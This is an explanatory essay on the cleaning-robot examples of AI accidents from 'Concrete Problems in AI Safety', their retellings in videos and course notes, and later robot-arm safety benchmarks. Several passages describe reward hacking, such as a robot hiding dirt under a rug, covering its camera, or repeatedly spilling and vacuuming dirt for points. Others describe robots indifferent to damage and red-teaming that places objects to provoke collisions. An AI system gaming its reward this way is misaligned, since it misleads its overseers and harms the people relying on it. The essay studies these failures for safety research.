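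Engineers usually deal with this by hard-coding a prohibition. They can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever it was trying to learn. In the office, a similar rule could keep the mop a metre away from every outlet. Rules like these work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Like the list of fines for broken vases, they miss anything the designers didn't think of. The rule about outlets does not cover a laptop charging on the floor, and the list of possible disasters for a system that runs a power grid could be very long.

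"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that a little prior knowledge should often make it possible to do better. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. The robot might similarly start in a simulated office, where shorting out sockets does no harm, and then explore the real one more cautiously. But the simulator has to include the dangers, and no simulator captures everything. The robot could also ask a person before trying anything risky, but, as in the oversight problem, it may need to try too many things, or try them too quickly, for anyone to judge.

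### Distributional shift

A robot can also do damage by repeating a habit that worked well somewhere else. In a factory it may learn that harsh chemicals are the best way to clean a floor, and then use them in an office. If the office has pets, the robot might wash them with soap because it has never seen a pet before.

In the 2016 paper's overview, the robot moves from an office to a factory floor, where its office strategies turn out to be dangerous. In the paper's later section on distributional shift and in Olah's blog post, it moves from a factory to an office instead. The argument works in either direction because it depends only on the two places being different.

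The failure is dangerous because the robot doesn't detect it. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a system that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

If the designers know roughly how the new conditions differ, they can reweight the old data. Suppose 90% of the floors in training were concrete and 10% were carpet, while in the office the shares are the other way round. Counting each carpet example nine times and each concrete example one-ninth of a time gives an estimate of how the robot will do in the office. In general, an example x gets the weight

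p\*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is how common it was in training and p\* is how common it will be in use.

The method assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in the factory and the office, which the designers can't test without labelled data from the office. It also works poorly for things that are rare in the factory. If an animal appears in 1 factory scene out of 10,000 and in 1 office scene out of 10, each factory animal has to count 1,000 times, and the estimate depends on a handful of cases. If there were no animals in the factory, there is nothing to reweight. The robot then needs some way to recognise that a cat is unfamiliar and to leave it alone until somebody can advise.

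### Hard cases

Amodei and colleagues list a shorted socket under negative side effects and a wet mop in an outlet under safe exploration. The damage may be identical, but the classification depends on the cause. If the robot knew what would happen and its reward did not account for sockets, the short circuit is a side effect, and a penalty would help. If the robot was finding out what an outlet does, the short circuit is a failure of exploration, and a penalty would come too late to prevent the first accident. If the robot had learned in a factory with waterproof sockets that mopping over them is harmless, and wrongly relied on that experience elsewhere, the cause is distributional shift.

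An investigator could tell these three cases apart by asking what the robot would have done with an accurate forecast of the short circuit. The robot whose reward ignores sockets would still have gone ahead, while the other two would have stopped, provided their rewards penalize the damage. A real robot might lack both the forecast and the penalty, and then fixing only one would not be enough.

Dirt under the rug is harder to classify because the type of failure depends on what the designer knew. A robot rewarded for a floor without visible dirt hides the dirt, which is reward hacking. If the designer believed that only visible dirt mattered, the objective was wrong, and the designer needs a better idea of what a clean floor is. The same behavior is also a failure of oversight if the designer knew that a full inspection would be better but could not carry one out every evening. In that case,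 the designer needs to make better use of a few inspections. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses the rug in its section on oversight, while Amodei, in the conversation that Conn published, put messes shoved into a closet under reward hacking.

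## Use in teaching, and how well the example fits real machines

Amodei called part of the cleaning robot's story a parable, but he had real failures in mind. In the conversation Conn published, he mentioned speech recognisers that did terribly on accented speech and Google photo software that had labelled people of colour as gorillas.

He wanted the example to lead to experiments. He disagreed mostly over tactics with people who worried about superhuman machines. He thought their scenarios might happen one day, and that they were the paper's own problems in a far more powerful system. But he preferred to work on failures that a researcher could look for in an existing system, so that each test would show which part of the problem was real and what to try next.

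The press found the housekeeping examples funny. In *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now*, Engadget told readers to put away their plans for underground bunkers, but noted that a 330-pound machine can do a lot of damage just by falling on someone. Amodei recalled mostly friendly headlines about Google getting practical. He also said that Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had objected mainly to the vagueness of earlier warnings, and that the paper gave them problems somebody could work on. He is not a neutral witness to his own paper's reception, but the Engadget article fits his account.

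### The robot in the classroom

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, believes that people often cite a book when they have only seen a summary or a video about it. In a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, he gave this as a reason for teaching on YouTube. The host said some of his technical videos had close to a million views. If Miles is right, many people know the vase example only from a retelling, so it matters what the retellings change.

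Miles presented the 2016 paper on the YouTube channel Computerphile about a year after it came out, and VoiceTube carries a transcript. He compares the office robot with an example from his earlier videos, in which a robot runs over a baby on its way to make a cup of tea. The baby makes the harm obvious, and it suits safe exploration because a robot must not try running over a baby even once. But any designer of a household robot would think of babies, so the example can't stand for the things nobody thinks to mention, as the vase does. Miles also uses the baby for two different problems, and viewers have to work out for themselves that the robot can predict the outcome in one and is still learning it in the other.

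The video explains the remaining problems without robots. It illustrates scalable oversight with a new employee deciding how many questions to ask the boss, and distributional shift with an out-of-date satnav that shows the car doing 70 miles an hour across a ploughed field because somebody has since built a road there. Both examples keep the original idea, and the satnav makes it especially clear that the machine doesn't detect anything wrong.

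Undated course notes from Simon Fraser University turn the robot into a vacuuming agent that might lose 100 points for seeing dirt and gain 120 for cleaning it up. It could avoid the penalty by putting a bucket over its head or staring at a wall.

Students can check the numbers, which don't quite support the story. If the penalty applies once per mess, an agent that sees a mess and cleans it gains 20 points, while an agent under the bucket gets zero. The bucket is the better choice only if the penalty recurs for as long as the dirt is in view. With two penalties before the mess is gone, for example, cleaning scores −80. Under the single penalty, the agent can instead exploit the reward by repeatedly tipping out dirt and vacuuming it up, gaining 20 points each time.

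The vase example has a similar difficulty. In the notes, the agent earns 100 points for picking up the box and 100 for taking it to a storage room, so it scores 200 whether or not it smashes the vase. The notes add that smashing it might be quicker, but the scoring doesn't penalize time, so the agent has no reason to do it. A 10-point penalty for smashing the vase lowers that route's score to 190, which is enough to make the agent go around the vase only because the longer route loses no points. If each step took away a point, the agent would smash the vase whenever going around it took more than ten extra steps.

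The notes present this fine as an "impact regularizer", the 2016 paper's term for a general penalty on change. A student could easily conclude that an impact penalty is a list of fines for particular objects, though the next lines partly correct this by adding that nobody could set a fine for every object. The notes also skip the detailed discussion of scalable oversight and distributional shift, so students learn much more about bad objectives than about robots with good ones. But they add a good example of a side effect whose value depends on the people in the room. A robot opens a window to clean it, and everyone enjoys the breeze in summer but minds it in winter.

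### Accidents with a company behind them

In all these versions, a well-meaning designer writes a formula and the robot causes harm by following it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that real accidents seldom happen this way. They took three of the original paper's five problems and found one or two real cases of each.

For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Such failures were to be expected in a test car, and a human operator was on board to catch them but was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

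In the second crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits. The investigators also faulted how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe use the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of a side effect. The contest exposed private viewing records, and subscribers sued. The harm fell on people with little say in the contest, while the company stood to gain from it. US law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. They also count harms that occur before a system acts, such as poor pay for the workers who label its training data and the energy used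 in training.

IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years, has been given as an example of the scalable oversight problem. Privacy laws prevented its developers from getting patient records, so its advice was based on guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The example matches the cleaning robot only loosely, because the robot's owner could check every wrapper and phone but would find it tedious, whereas Watson's developers could not get the records at all.

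Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should pay more attention to engineering practice and to the people a system affects, and less to the designer's intentions alone. This is a fair warning to anyone who treats the five problems as a complete account of AI accidents. It applies less to the 2016 paper, which limits itself to harm that a designer did not intend. Amodei said in 2016 that he was also interested in fairness and economic effects, and that different researchers could work on different problems. Raji and Dobbe acknowledge that the paper also describes side effects as a stand-in for externalities, meaning harm to other people.

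Recognising an externality doesn't give a company a reason to prevent it, though. A better impact penalty would not have protected Netflix's subscribers, because the harm came from exposing their records, not from the films the software recommended. The car crashes are more mixed. Either an attentive operator or software that recognised the pedestrian in Tempe might have saved her. An office with a cleaning robot would likewise need both a sensible reward function and someone who follows up when it breaks things.

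### Robots that knock things over

Many of today's general-purpose robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train these models mainly to imitate demonstrations, so these robots, unlike the cleaning robot in the example, often have no reward function that could omit the vase.

Models that control robot arms still knock things over. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in simulation. The researchers recorded the arm's path during an ordinary run, placed an object such as a wine bottle in that path, and moved the object after each harmless run until the arm hit it or did something else unsafe. Within ten rounds, unsafe behaviour occurred in 64.9% of trials for the weakest model and 95.5% for the worst affected, up from a range of 38.7% to 57.0% before the researchers adjusted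 the positions. They also set cups along the path of a real arm, which knocked them over, and reported unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

These figures show what can happen when somebody arranges the table to cause it, but not how often it would happen otherwise. They also don't show why it happens. The robot in the 2016 paper can foresee that it will break the vase and loses no reward for doing so, whereas a real arm may hit a bottle because it has misjudged where the bottle is. In some of the scenes, the arm moved toward the added object and almost never finished its task, which looks more like a mistake than indifference to the object.

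*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how often unsafe events occur, since it checked for them in each run of standard, unmodified simulated tasks. Fifteen models that succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks still had an unsafe event in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs included one.

Many of these events have little to do with vases, since the checks also cover pressing too hard on furniture and tilting a held object. The closest counterpart to breaking the vase is pushing a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, which happened in 9.7% of the tabletop runs where the check applied and 4.7% of the kitchen runs. A 5-millimetre push would not knock over most vases, however. Some of the checks may also be too strict. When the job was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke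 a rule, so the task may need some contact that the rules forbid. Fan and colleagues leave that question open.

### Clumsy or indifferent?

There is good evidence for clumsiness. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of a leading model doing simulated household chores. The robot's collisions were almost always with things it was not handling at the time, such as furniture or a container. The researchers attributed this to a lack of obstacle awareness, and found it striking because the rooms were not especially cluttered. Fan and colleagues' results point the same way, since 58% of failed runs were unsafe, compared with 22% of successful ones.

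Clumsiness does not seem to explain all the damage, since more capable models are not always safer. In one group of five kitchen models that Fan and colleagues compared, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The researchers also collected 607 pairs of successful runs by a single model. Both runs in each pair had the same starting position, but one was safe and the other unsafe. They then trained the model to prefer the safe run. On a set of tabletop tasks, this raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model could already do these tasks safely, but its earlier training had not favoured the safe runs over the unsafe ones. Fan and colleagues write that nothing in current training or evaluation "penalizes an unsafe path to the goal".

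Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the vase argument in *OopsieVerse*. They gave every object in a simulated home a health score from 0 to 100, which falls when the object is hit hard or, in one of their two simulators, heated or soaked. They then used reinforcement learning to train a robot from scratch to place a plate, either with the task reward alone or with a multiple of the damage subtracted from that reward at each step, like an impact penalty. A run counted as safe only if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed above 95. Almost no runs were safe with the task reward alone, but more than 80% were with the damage penalty. The robot and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the change in reward.

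This puts the 2016 argument into practice, at least for one task in a simulator. The damage penalty also avoids part of the problem with setting separate penalties for particular objects, because one formula covers plates, laptops and eggs. But someone still has to enter how fragile each object is, so the method still needs a list, now in the form of a table of material properties. Balaji and colleagues suggest that language models could fill in the table.

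A robot trained by imitation, without any reward, can show the same indifference if the people giving the demonstrations are careless. Nothing real breaks in a simulator, and operators who could not see the health scores gave rougher demonstrations than those who could. Balaji and colleagues trained one robot on these rougher demonstrations and another on a collection with damaging runs removed, then moved both to a real arm. The tasks were to shelve a cereal box beside fragile objects and to pour water near a laptop. The first robot behaved unsafely in 75% of trials and the second in 15%, though each had only 20 trials. They completed about the same number of tasks.

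The usual scoring misses such differences. Rasouli and colleagues point out that BEHAVIOR-1K, a standard set of household tasks, is scored only on the final state of the objects the task is about. A robot that drops the chopping board while slicing vegetables loses no points, just as the robot in the parable loses none for breaking the vase. Scoring only task success can miss a lot of damage. In tests by Balaji and colleagues, GR00T, a widely used model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%. They designed the tasks to include tempting shortcuts that cause damage, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary kitchen.

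### Does it help to know that vases break?

In 2016 Amodei said that machines lacked the common sense that keeps people from doing damage while pursuing a goal. Language models have since learned a lot about what breaks, and many robots now use them to plan. Lack of that knowledge is therefore no longer a good explanation for the broken vase, but the robot still has to apply the knowledge when it acts.

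Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested this with simulated kitchens that contained hazards, such as a phone lying in a sink where the robot was about to wash a knife. They asked each of eleven models whether anything in the scene was dangerous and, separately, had it choose the robot's next action. The correct choice was to deal with the hazard first. Given a written description of the scene as well as a picture, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 92.5% of the hazards but acted correctly on only 60.1%. For threats to property, the figures were 85.7% and 35.7%. The researchers tested this model on 100 scenes across six kinds of hazard, so the figures for any one kind rest on few cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

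A robot that moves a phone out of a sink is also doing more than one that leaves a vase alone, because somebody else created the danger. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests cases in which the robot's own plan would cause the harm. The thirteen language models tested often refused openly destructive orders, such as cutting a cable that was holding up a television. They did much worse when a harmless request needed a precaution, such as taking the flammable wrapping off a sandwich before toasting it. These requests are closer to the vase example, because the user asks for something reasonable without mentioning the precaution.

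Knowledge seems to restrain a robot's movements even less when a single model handles everything from the camera image to the motion of the arm. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They trained four models only on the safe versions. As the models got better at these, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones, although their training had included no dangerous instructions. The models had learned how to put things down but had no practice in deciding where they shouldn't put them.

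Chen and colleagues also tried having a second model watch the scene and stop the arm, but the arm's safety was then limited by how well that model perceived the scene. This limitation matters in homes. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 438 videos of household robots heading for an accident, and the models often missed the objects that made the scene dangerous.
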